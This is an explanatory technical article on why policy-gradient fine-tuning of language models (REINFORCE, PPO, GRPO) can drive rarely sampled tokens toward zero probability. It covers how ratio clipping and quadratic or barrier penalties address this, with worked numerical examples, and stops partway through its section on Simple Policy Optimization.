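# Probability collapse in policy-gradient fine-tuning, and barrier penalties against it

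## What are policy-gradient fine-tuning and the probability ratio?

Policy-gradient fine-tuning is a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts an already trained model, today most often a language model. The model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. An action from a low-scoring answer can lose probability with each update until the model almost never takes it, even though the score may have been noise and the action may be useful elsewhere. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues, 2026), which studies teams of cooperating agents, calls this probability collapse. It proposes a barrier penalty that grows without limit as the ratio of the action's current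 probability to its starting probability approaches zero.

### Policies, advantages and the REINFORCE gradient

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe language models this way in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a survey of the field. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

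The network's last layer produces a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit and written z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. With finite logits, a softmax policy can bring a token's probability arbitrarily close to zero but never exactly to zero. The running example uses a vocabulary of three tokens. At some point in a text, the policy assigns probability 0.90 to "so", 0.09 to "but" and 0.01 to "yet".

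The reward is a number that scores an answer. It may come from a model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks the result of a maths problem. A reward of 0.6 means little by itself, so training subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. The difference is the advantage, A, which is negative when the answer did worse than expected.

Williams (1992) gave the basic learning rule in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, under the name REINFORCE. Each parameter moves by a learning rate, times reward minus baseline, times the gradient of the log-probability of the action the network took. In current notation, with a for the action and s for the situation, the gradient of the expected reward J is

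∇J = E[ A · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Williams proved that the average update under any rule of this form never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it is proportional to that gradient when all parameters share one learning rate. This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled action, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. That average is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is always one. A well-chosen baseline reduces the noise in the updates, but the baseline also determines which samples count as bad. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, a failed sample contributes nothing to the update, whereas with a baseline of 0.5, every failed sample pushes down the probability of its own actions.

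Raising log π(a) raises the sampled token's logit in proportion to 1 − π(a) and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. A negative advantage reverses the signs. Suppose "so", "but" and "yet" have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the model samples "but" and receives an advantage of −1. A step of size one, which is far larger than anything in practice, changes their logits by +0.90, −0.91 and +0.01, and their probabilities become roughly 0.980, 0.016 and 0.004. "So", which was already dominant, gained all the probability that the other two lost. "Yet" lost more than half of its probability even though it was not sampled and its logit rose slightly, because the logit of "so" rose much more.

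### Reusing samples: the ratio and PPO

The REINFORCE gradient holds only for samples from the current policy. After one update, the batch comes from an older policy, so the gradient no longer justifies further updates on it. Reusing each batch would still be useful, because generating answers takes a lot of compute. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, which introduced PPO. They observed that taking repeated steps on A · log π with the same data is not well justified and often leads to destructively large updates.

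Importance sampling offers a correction. An average over the current policy equals an average over the old policy, the frozen copy of the model that generated the batch, provided that each sample carries the weight

r = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

This is the probability ratio, r. It equals 1 before the first update. After the step in the example, r is about 0.18 for "but", 0.45 for "yet" and 1.09 for "so". Multiplying the ratio by the advantage A gives the per-sample surrogate, r·A, which is the term that one sample contributes to the training objective. Its gradient is r·A·∇ log π, which equals the REINFORCE gradient at r = 1 and differs from it as r moves away from 1. When the advantage is negative, r·A is largest at r = 0, so maximizing it pushes the sample's probability toward 0, which can lead to collapse.

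For text, the correction is only approximate. Correcting for a whole answer properly would require weighting it by the product of all its tokens' ratios. A product over thousands of tokens is extremely noisy, so the usual objective weights each token by its own ratio alone. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true difference in expected reward between two policies equals a token-by-token surrogate minus an error term that contains the ratios of all the later tokens. Close to r = 1, the error is second-order and does little harm, but further away, improving the surrogate is not guaranteed to improve the reward.

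PPO therefore limits how much a sample can gain from moving its ratio. Its objective for one sample is

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. With the common setting ε = 0.2 the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. A sample with positive advantage stops contributing a gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a sample with negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. The bare surrogate r·A scored −0.39, worse than random, because of a very bad result on one task. Clipping removes the incentive to move further without pulling back a ratio that has already left the range.

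### GRPO and current practice

PPO as first applied to language models needs a critic, a second network that estimates the baseline at every token. The critic is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, to do without it. The old policy generates a group of G answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer i is

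A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the answer receives this same advantage. Suppose right answers get reward 1 and wrong ones get 0. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token of a right answer gets +1.73 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.58. If six of the eight are right, each token of the two wrong answers gets −1.73. Wrong answers therefore get a larger penalty per token when they are rarer in the group, and the correct steps in a wrong answer get the same penalty as the mistake. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

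The rest of GRPO is PPO's clipped objective plus a penalty on distance from a reference policy, which is a fixed or rarely updated model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref), the average under π of log(π/π_ref). The original run used 64 answers per question and a penalty coefficient of 0.04. It made only one update per batch, so the ratios were all 1 at the moment of the update and clipping had no effect.

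Qi and colleagues describe PPO as the de facto standard for reinforcement learning on language models and count GRPO as a variant because it uses the same clipped ratio. Practitioners have changed other parts. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows what it calls recent practice and does not divide by the standard deviation, which in the example of two right answers in eight leaves advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. Practitioners have also weakened or removed the anchor to the reference policy. *Frontier Learning* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems of the right difficulty, sets the anchor's coefficient to zero except in long runs, where it is 0.0001. With so little anchoring, keeping a token's probability from sinking depends mostly on how the ratio is treated.

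### Two reasons why the ratio moves

The more obvious reason is learning itself. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) defines staleness as the number of model updates made from one batch of samples before the model generates new ones. At a staleness of 1, every update uses fresh samples. The paper gives 4 as a typical value and tests values up to 1,024. *Frontier Learning* also has a staleness of 4, since it samples batches of 64 problems and uses 16 per update. The higher the staleness, the more times updates can lower the probability of the same badly scored tokens using the same old score.

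*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) directly tests moderate staleness, on a model with about a billion parameters and school-level maths problems. Each batch of 256 answers was used for 32 consecutive updates, and the runs differed only in how they treated the ratio. Two schemes with a clipped ratio ended at 52 to 54 percent accuracy, level with training on fresh samples. Ignoring the ratio, or using it without clipping, lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points. The runs were short (80 steps, two seeds), but this gap was much larger than the difference between seeds. The results suggest that the ratio alone does not make stale data safe to train on, and that much of the benefit comes from limiting it.

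The second reason is that training systems generate answers with one piece of software, an inference engine built for speed, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that the two engines can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load identical parameters, because they round numbers at different points and use different arithmetic routines. This difference is called the training–inference mismatch.

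Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Let p be the probability that the training engine assigns to a sampled token under the old parameters, and q the probability that the inference engine assigned when it generated the token. Then

π/q = (π/p) · (p/q)

The factor π/p measures how much learning has changed the token's probability, and p/q measures how much the engines' probabilities for that token differ. Either old probability, p or q, can be the denominator of the ratio. Yu and colleagues clip π/p and account for p/q with a separate weight, while Qi and colleagues use q as the denominator directly.

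The mismatch distorts the ratio most for rare tokens. Yu and colleagues show that p/q = p + (1 − p)·exp(ε), where ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for the token (the log-odds of p being log(p/(1 − p))). Suppose ε is 0.5 for two tokens in the running example. For "so", at 0.90, the ratio becomes 1.06, well inside PPO's range. For "yet", at 0.01, it becomes 1.64. In their measurements, the typical size of ε hardly depended on the token's probability, so rare tokens have noisier ratios simply because they are rare. The effect is strongest in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can select a different sub-network, and the disagreement then grows through the later layers.

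### Three kinds of collapse

The literature uses "collapse" for several things. In probability collapse, the probability of one sampled action falls toward zero. In entropy collapse, the entropy of the whole distribution falls. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over all tokens; it is high when many tokens have a reasonable chance of being sampled and zero when one token is certain. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats entropy as a proxy for the variety of reasoning paths a model can sample. In training collapse, rewards or test scores drop, often abruptly, and may not recover.

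| Policy | "so" | "but" | "yet" | Entropy | Smallest ratio to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Probability collapse of "yet" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.000001 | 0.67 | 0.0001 |
| Entropy collapse | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

In the second row, the probability of "yet" has fallen almost to zero while entropy has nearly doubled, so high entropy doesn't prove that no token has collapsed. In the third row, the policy has lost more than two thirds of its entropy although no token has a ratio near zero. In practice, entropy loss and near-zero ratios often occur together, because pushing down rare tokens tends to raise the probability of the dominant one, as in the single step worked out earlier.

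The table has no row for training collapse because it can't be determined from these numbers. Losing "yet" is harmless if "so" and "but" both lead to correct answers, but serious if "yet" opens the only line of argument that solves some later problem, and the rewards may not reflect that loss until the problem comes up. Training can also collapse through damage at other points in the text while this distribution stays the same. Entropy is also only loosely linked to performance. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies with lower entropy throughout training ended up performing worse, but that a difference in entropy confined to the last steps hardly mattered.

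## Why can the objective favour zero probability?

Suppose the policy in the running example samples "yet", which has probability 0.01, and the answer scores badly, so that A = −1. If training reuses this sample for several updates, its term in the objective is usually either r·A or A·log π. Both terms have the same gradient at r = 1, and both keep increasing as the probability of "yet" falls toward zero. They differ in how strongly their gradients lower the probability once it is small.

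### A falling line and an unbounded logarithm

The surrogate r·A is linear in r, with slope A. With A = −1, it equals −1 at the start (r = 1), −0.5 when the probability has halved, and 0 at r = 0. Since r can't be negative, 0 is the highest value the term can reach. The maximum is at r = 0 for any negative advantage, whether −0.01 or −10; the size of the advantage changes only the slope. A softmax policy can only approach this maximum, but every further decrease in probability still increases the term.

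Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that expected reward is linear in the probabilities of whole answers, so its maximum normally lies where some answers have probability zero. This can be correct, since a policy that maximizes reward never gives an answer that is truly worse than the best one. But r·A has the same maximum even when A is a single unreliable score.

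Dropping the ratio leaves A·log π, which has the correct gradient on fresh samples. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, examine what happens when the samples come from an older policy. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, following this gradient on average means maximizing

Σ_good π_old(y)·log π(y) − Σ_bad π_old(y)·log π(y)

where y runs over the good answers in the first sum and the bad answers in the second. The first sum can never exceed zero. The second enters with a minus sign and has no upper limit, because log π falls to minus infinity as π goes to zero. Sending the probability of one bad answer toward zero is therefore enough to raise the whole objective without limit. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that this drives logits toward minus infinity and, without safeguards, ends in degenerate output.

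The logarithm also exaggerates the benefit of suppression. Since log r is never greater than r − 1, A·log r is at least as large as A·(r − 1) when A is negative. With A = −1, pushing "yet" down to r = 0.01 gains 0.99 under A·(r − 1) and 4.6 under A·log r. More generally, Cao and colleagues prove that, on data from another policy, an update can leave the best policy unchanged only if it weights each answer by its whole-answer ratio or combines a KL penalty with a matching baseline, and plain A·log π does neither.

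Le Roux and colleagues also tried the unweighted gradient on Llama 3 8B, using 16 stored answers for each school-level maths problem. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as the policy moved away from the one that generated the data. By the end, the great majority of outputs did not state an answer in the required form.

### Fresh samples and reused samples

With fresh samples, the policy determines how often an action can lose probability. "Yet" is drawn about once in a hundred samples when its probability is 0.01, and about once in ten thousand when it is 0.0001. Each bad draw pushes its logit down by |A|·(1 − π), so the average push per draw is |A|·π·(1 − π), which approaches zero as π does. Le Roux and colleagues give this as the reason the unbounded objective does not cause this problem on fresh samples.

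In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) find the same factor π·(1 − π) when they analyse language models that learn only from wrong answers. They observe that the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 63.2 to 75.7 percent on the MATH benchmark when trained only to make its own wrong answers less likely, and its entropy stayed close to that of the original model. The samples were nearly fresh, with a staleness of only 4.

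Fresh sampling also provides new evidence. The next time the model writes "yet", the rest of the answer will be different and the score may be too, so later scores can outweigh an unlucky first one. This requires the model to write "yet" again. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La et al., 2025) stresses that when correct answers have very low probability, training on the model's own samples gives no signal to bring them back. Fresh sampling therefore stops the suppression of a rare action but may not reverse it.

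Reused data has neither safeguard. The sample of "yet" stays in the batch with its old score however rare the token has become, so the policy can keep suppressing it, as Tian and colleagues note for GRPO with a very wide clipping range. The ratio r corrects the strength of the push but doesn't update the score. An action appears in the old batch with frequency π_old, and π_old·r = π, so r·A pushes on average as hard as fresh sampling would. A·log π makes neither correction, so the push doesn't weaken as the token becomes rarer.

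Reusing samples does no such damage when all the weights are positive. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study an algorithm with non-negative rewards that takes S gradient steps on reward times log π before drawing new samples. Each round moves the policy toward a fixed target, which is the old probabilities multiplied by the rewards and rescaled to sum to one. Every action with a positive reward keeps some probability in that target. For a choice among K actions, they prove that the policy converges to the best action for any fixed S, with a shortfall in reward that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps.

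Reuse can speed up learning. If the best action starts at a small probability x, training on fresh samples can stay near worse actions for at least on the order of (1/x)^(K−1) steps. With S of about 1/x, the algorithm needs on the order of (1/x)·log(1/x) steps. For three actions and x = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps with fresh samples and about 460 with reuse. The proofs use exact averages instead of finite samples, but they show that stale data alone is not enough for a runaway fall, which also needs negative weights.

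### The same push in three coordinates

How strongly an objective pushes depends on which variable is being pushed, and arguments that overlook this often go wrong. The push on r is the derivative of the surrogate with respect to r. Multiplying it by r gives the push on log r. Multiplying again by 1 − π, the factor from the REINFORCE update, gives the direct push on the sampled action's logit.

| Push on | r·A | A·log π |
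|---|---|---|
| r | A | A/r |
| log r | A·r | A |
| the logit | A·r·(1 − π) | A·(1 − π) |

For a rare token such as "yet", 1 − π is almost 1, so the last two rows are nearly equal. Suppose its ratio r has fallen to 0.01 and A = −1. Under r·A, the push is −1 on r and about −0.01 on the logit. Under A·log π, it is −100 on r and about −1 on the logit. As r falls further, r·A keeps a constant push on r, but its push on the logit shrinks towards zero. The push of A·log π on r keeps growing, while its push on the logit stays near −1.

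A maximum at a positive probability occurs at the same probability in all three coordinates. Speed is easier to read from the logit, because the network outputs logits and training changes them by changing the network's parameters.

In *From log π to π*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that a constant weight on the gradient of log π is equivalent to a weight of 1/π on the gradient of π, and they object that this weight diverges as π vanishes. The algebra is right, but the gradient of π shrinks in proportion to π, so the push on the logit stays constant. A constant push is still a problem on reused data, and not only with the naive objective. Fu and colleagues show that CISPO and GPPO, two recent variants of clipping, keep a fixed weight of 1 − ε on bad samples whose ratio has fallen below the clipping range. With ε = 0.2, such a sample keeps pushing a rare token's logit down with a strength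 of about 0.8·|A|.

The factor r in the r·A column makes the gradient strong for bad actions that are becoming common and weak for those that are already rare. *Rewards as Labels* (2026), which recasts this kind of training as classification, describes GRPO's gradient as growing exponentially with log r, which is the same as growing in proportion to r. A bad sample whose probability has risen fivefold therefore has five times the weight in the gradient that it had at the start. According to the paper, a few such samples can dominate the gradient of a whole group.

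### How fast the probability falls

An idealized case shows the difference between a fading and a constant push most clearly. Training runs continuously on one bad sample, with |A| = 1 and an action rare enough that log r changes at the same rate as the logit. Time t is scaled so that a full-strength push lowers the logit by 1 per unit of time.

Under r·A, log r falls at rate r. This means that 1/r grows by 1 per unit of time, and since r starts at 1,

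r = 1 / (1 + t)

Under A·log π, log r falls at the constant rate 1, which gives

r = exp(−t)

| t | r under r·A | r under A·log π |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The two curves are still close at t = 1. By t = 10, the probability of "yet" has fallen from 0.01 to about 0.0009 under r·A and to about 0.0000005 under A·log π. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before under r·A, but always takes 0.69 units under A·log π. The ratio weight makes the collapse much slower, but neither curve levels off above zero.

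Researchers have found the same contrast in unlearning, where developers try to make a model forget certain texts, so every sample is negative and the data is always reused. The simplest method lowers log π on those texts, which is A·log π with A = −1. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that its push on an already forgotten sample does not diminish. They propose an alternative, NPO, whose gradient has an extra weight, which in the simplest setting is 2r/(1 + r), with r taken relative to the model before unlearning. The weight equals 1 at the start and is close to 2r when r is small, so it fades much as the push of r·A does. For a logistic regression model, they prove that the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to t under the simple method and to log t under NPO. These rates match the idealized case, where the logit falls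 by t under A·log π and by log(1 + t) under r·A.

They also tested both methods on Llama 2 7B, trained on biographies of 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget 1 percent of them, the simple method reached its best result at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. NPO was much more stable. The experiment measured forgetting and general ability, not the probability of each token, but an early peak followed by a sharp decline is what a push that never fades would produce.

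### Why a negative advantage may be noise

GRPO gives every token the score of its whole answer, so a negative advantage does not always identify a bad token, and a fast fall in that token's probability is not necessarily efficient learning. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) proves that, where clipping is inactive, reversing the sign of the score exactly reverses the push on the logits at every token. The direction of the push therefore does not indicate what an individual token contributed.

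This shared score acts most strongly on less likely tokens. Zhu and colleagues point out that the factor 1 − π protects tokens with probabilities near 1, such as routine grammar. At a probability of 0.90, "so" gets a push of 0.10 on its logit, while "yet", at 0.01, gets 0.99.

The group of answers adds a second source of error. Suppose that answers with "yet" succeed three times in four, and all other answers to the question succeed half the time. In a group of eight, "yet" will usually appear once or not at all. When it appears once, its answer fails one time in four, which gives it a negative advantage unless all the other answers fail too. So in about a quarter of the groups where "yet" appears once, the update lowers the probability of a token that is better than the alternatives. At a probability of 0.01, "yet" appears in only about one group in 13, and once its ratio has fallen to 0.09,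 in about one in 140, so it can take many groups to sample the token again and correct the error.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on the loss of alternative solution strategies, treats the randomness of a finite group as an error term in the advantage. The resulting error in the update averages to zero over the groups the model could have drawn. But a reused batch is only one of those draws, so every update on it includes the same advantage error.

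A good answer can still get a negative advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a GRPO group always sum to zero, so unless all rewards are equal, training pushes down the probability of some answers, however good the group is. If half the answers get a reward of 0.90 and half get 0.89, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the second half an advantage of −1, the same as if they had received no reward and the others full reward.

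Some methods use one average for the whole batch as the baseline. *BASIS* (2026), a paper on estimating advantages from a single answer per question, says this average may be a poor approximation for any particular question. With graded rewards, even the best answer to a hard question can then fall below the baseline.

In multi-agent training, an agent's correct action can lose probability because of a teammate's mistake. Wijesundara and colleagues consider teams in which each agent has its own ratio but the advantage reflects the joint outcome. Suppose two robots are lifting a table. One lifts correctly, but the other tries a random movement and drops its end, so both actions get a negative advantage. The second robot may do its part next time, but by then the correct lift may have lost much of its probability.

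### From one sample to the whole objective

The optimum for one sample's term may not be the optimum for the whole objective. Probabilities sum to one, so two actions with negative advantages can't both fall to zero unless a third action's probability rises. Averaged over a large batch from the old policy, the r·A terms come to Σ π(a)·A(a). Suppose the average advantages of "so", "but" and "yet" in one context are −0.2, −1 and −0.5. The sum is highest when "so" has probability 1, although its own term would be highest at zero. If the advantages are +0.2, +1 and −0.5 instead, the sum is highest when "but" has probability 1, which leaves "so" at zero despite its positive advantage. The optimum of the whole objective still puts most actions at zero, but which ones depends on how their advantages compare, not just on the sign of each.

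For A·log π, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, solve the whole problem for a policy with one free logit per answer. Each answer y has reward R(y), and V is the baseline. The weight of an answer is

w(y) = π_old(y)·(R(y) − V)

If V is below the old policy's average reward, training converges to

π(y) = max(w(y) − τ, 0) / (average reward − V)

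where the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. It is never negative, so every answer with a below-baseline reward ends at zero, as the argument about a single term suggests.

Some answers with good rewards also end at zero probability. If "so", "but" and "yet" are complete answers with rewards 1, 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.91. With V = 0.5, the weights are 0.45, −0.045 and 0.005, and the threshold τ is 0.04. "So" ends with probability 1. "Yet" earns the same reward but ends at zero, because it was too rare in the old data for its weight to exceed τ. With V = 0, no weight is negative, and "yet" keeps a probability of 0.011.

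When V equals the average reward, as it does when training subtracts the group mean, the probability of every answer except those with the largest weight decays exponentially towards zero. This result applies to the whole objective. Arnal and colleagues compared this baseline with one 0.1 lower on Llama 3.1 8B, generating new answers to maths problems only every 250 updates. Accuracy collapsed in all seven runs with the group mean as baseline, while seven runs with the lower baseline were more stable. They tracked accuracy and entropy, so the runs agree with the theory but don't show that any particular answer's probability fell.

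A real language model doesn't have a free logit for each answer. The same parameters produce every probability, so a sample also affects answers to other questions. Nguyen and colleagues express the effect of a small step on question x and answer y as

change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · A(x, y) · K

where η is the learning rate and K is the dot product of the gradients of log π(y | x) and log π(y′ | x′). For a sample's effect on itself, K is a squared length and can't be negative. Between different samples it can have either sign. A well-scored answer elsewhere can therefore hold up a token that its own sample pushes down, and a badly scored one can lower the probability of an answer that is not in the batch at all.

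In their experiments on maths problems, the harmful direction prevailed, and as training went on, updates increasingly lowered the log-probability of correct answers that the original model had given to other problems. Sharing parameters therefore doesn't reliably prevent collapse, but it does make the strength of each sample's push matter. Under r·A, a reused sample has little influence once r is small, so other samples largely determine what happens to its action, whereas under A·log π it still competes with them at full strength.

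## Do clipping and quadratic penalties prevent it?

PPO's clipping stops a badly scored sample from pushing its own ratio further below the clipping range, but it doesn't pull the ratio back, and other influences can still lower it. A newer method, Simple Policy Optimization, replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty that does pull the ratio back, but the pull becomes very weak near r = 0, where collapse happens.

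### The clipped gradient, case by case

The slope of PPO's clipped term in r is either A or zero:

| | r below 1 − ε | r inside the range | r above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > 0 | A | A | 0 |
| A < 0 | 0 | A | A |

The gradient is zero when the ratio has left the range in the direction the score favours. When the ratio has left in the opposite direction, the gradient stays active and can correct it. Schulman and colleagues included the minimum in the formula to allow this correction. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried PPO without the minimum, so samples lost their gradient on both sides of the range. Training failed on every task.

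Suppose the policy samples "yet" with probability 0.01, with A = −1 and ε = 0.2. The clipped term rises from −1 at r = 1 to −0.8 at r = 0.8, then stays at −0.8 down to r = 0, so a probability of 0.008 is as good as a probability of zero. Without clipping, zero would be the only optimum. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves the general version, that for a negative advantage, every ratio at or below the lower limit maximizes the clipped term.

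Good actions can also get stuck near zero probability. If other samples have pushed a good action down to r = 0.01, its own sample still has slope A in r, but for A = 1 the push on log r is only 0.01. In the idealized case used earlier, the action needs 99 units of time to return to r = 1.

### How a clipped ratio keeps falling

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping does not limit the ratio itself. The ratio can fall far below 0.8 in several ways.

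One way a probability can collapse despite clipping is through a single large step. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) points out that all ratios equal 1 when training on a batch begins, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. In the first worked example, one oversized step took "but" from r = 1 to r = 0.18, and clipping at 0.8 would not have changed that step.

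Momentum can also carry a ratio further, because optimizers such as Adam follow a running average of recent gradients. With the usual averaging factor of 0.9, a steady gradient that drops to zero still contributes about nine more steps' worth of movement. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the region outside the range a dead zone, where the ratio drifts without feedback from its own sample. In its experiments, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 reduced PPO's performance by 54.5 percent, while the paper's own method, which pulls the ratio back with a bounded force, lost 0.9 percent. The test measured performance, so it supports the drift explanation only indirectly.

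Other samples have the most lasting effect, because all samples change the same parameters. Wang, He and colleagues prove that if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves a clipped ratio outward, a small enough step will move it further out. They found that this condition held in 25 to 45 percent of a million samples from benchmark tasks, depending on the task.

In a softmax policy, some of this pressure comes from other tokens at the same point in the text. "So" starts at 0.90, and its probability would have to rise to 1.08, which is impossible, to reach the upper ratio limit of 1.2. The term for a well-scored sample of "so" therefore keeps increasing until "so" has probability 1 and "but" and "yet" have probability 0. With ε = 0.2, the same is true of any token whose old probability is above 0.83.

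Limiting the ratios of sampled actions also doesn't protect unsampled ones. If the batch contains "so" and "but" but not "yet", the policy can move to probabilities of 0.91 for "so", 0.09 for "but" and 0 for "yet". The two sampled ratios are then 1.01 and 1, well inside the range. Wang and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, with three or more actions, KL(π_old‖π) can be infinite even when the sampled ratio stays within its limits.

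### What measurements of the ratio show

Wang, He and colleagues measured ratios on simulated robotics tasks, where actions are continuous and r compares probability densities. With ε = 0.2, more than 30 percent of the ratios were outside the clipping range at the end of an epoch on three of the tasks, and the largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task. Clipping still made a considerable difference. When they widened the range to ε = 0.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios grew much further and training failed on all the tasks.

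Engstrom and colleagues also found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit, this time on a simulated humanoid. The average KL divergence between successive policies nevertheless stayed within the 0.07 bound they used for TRPO, an older method that constrains this average directly. The average can stay that small even when a token's probability collapses. If the probability of "yet" falls from 0.01 to zero and the other tokens share it in proportion to their own probabilities, KL(π‖π_old) is only 0.01.

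The two groups disagree about how much clipping matters for performance. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO performed about as well without clipping. They had tuned the implementation settings for the unclipped version, which probably explains much of the disagreement. With suitable settings, the policy may not move far enough for clipping to matter.

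Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported more extreme ratios in *Simple Policy Optimization*. They averaged |r − 1| over each batch and recorded the highest average in each run. With seven-layer policy networks, PPO's highest average was between 113 and 4,019 on six robotics tasks. With three-layer networks, it was below 0.23 on four of the tasks and above 2,500 on the other two.

These figures show that clipping does not bound the ratio, but they provide little evidence about probability collapse. A ratio that falls to zero adds at most 1 to the sum of |r − 1|, so averages in the thousands must come from ratios that rose far above 1. The largest ratio in a batch also does not show whether other ratios fell.

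Wijesundara and colleagues also recorded the smallest ratios, in runs of about a billion steps on two multi-agent tasks. Under clipping, the smallest ratios declined gradually in simulated air combat and dropped sharply early in training in robot navigation. This is more direct evidence that clipped ratios can keep falling. However, the upper and lower clipping limits were tuned separately, and the lower limit could be set anywhere from 0.1 to 0.95, so some of the decline may have been within the chosen limit.

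### An uneven range

Although PPO's range of 0.8 to 1.2 is symmetric around 1, it allows a larger proportional decrease than increase. A token whose probability has fallen to 0.8 of its old value must grow by a factor of 1.25 to recover, but the upper limit is 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, the range extends 0.22 downward and 0.18 upward. Wijesundara and colleagues identify this as a bias toward lowering probabilities. At ε = 0.2, the bias is small within a single update, but it can add up over many. It also grows quickly with ε. At ε = 0.5, a token's probability can fall by half and must then double to recover, but the upper limit is 1.5.

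A fixed clipping range also lets the probabilities of rare actions change less in absolute terms. With ε = 0.2, "yet" can rise only from 0.01 to 0.012, while "but" can rise from 0.09 to 0.108. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* shows how this can lead a common action to displace a better one. In its example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50 and starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The simplified model has no baseline, and each update moves the sampled action's probability to its limit and spreads the difference over the other actions.

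- The best action comes up 20 percent of the time and gains 0.04.
- The middling action comes up 60 percent of the time, gains 0.12, and takes 0.06 of that from the best action.
- The bad action comes up 20 percent of the time and loses 0.04, half of which goes to the best action.

On average, the best action's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.176 in one update, even though its reward is positive and it never receives a negative push. In repeated trials of this problem and a version with continuous actions, about 30 percent of runs got stuck on a worse action. The paper proposes a wider clipping range for rare actions, which lets the probability of a good rare action rise further but also lets that of a badly scored one fall further.

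### A quadratic penalty instead of a clip

Wang, He and colleagues proposed replacing the flat part of PPO's objective with a slope in the opposite direction, which they called rollback. When a badly scored sample's ratio r is below 1 − ε, this slope pushes the ratio back up. In most of their robotics experiments, the slope in r was 0.3·|A|. Far fewer ratios fell outside the range than with PPO, and performance was much better on four of six robotics tasks.

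Simple Policy Optimization, or SPO, goes further and removes the clip entirely. Its per-sample surrogate is

r·A − (|A| / 2ε)·(r − 1)²

The slope in r is A − (|A|/ε)·(r − 1). For a negative advantage, A = −|A|, so the slope becomes

|A|·(1 − ε − r) / ε

This derivative is positive below r = 1 − ε and negative above it, so the surrogate has its only maximum there. With ε = 0.2, the optimum is at r = 0.8, whether the advantage is −0.01 or −100. For positive advantages, the same calculation gives r = 1 + ε. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies the penalty to controllers that plan by sampling, gives the same optima for all nonzero advantages.

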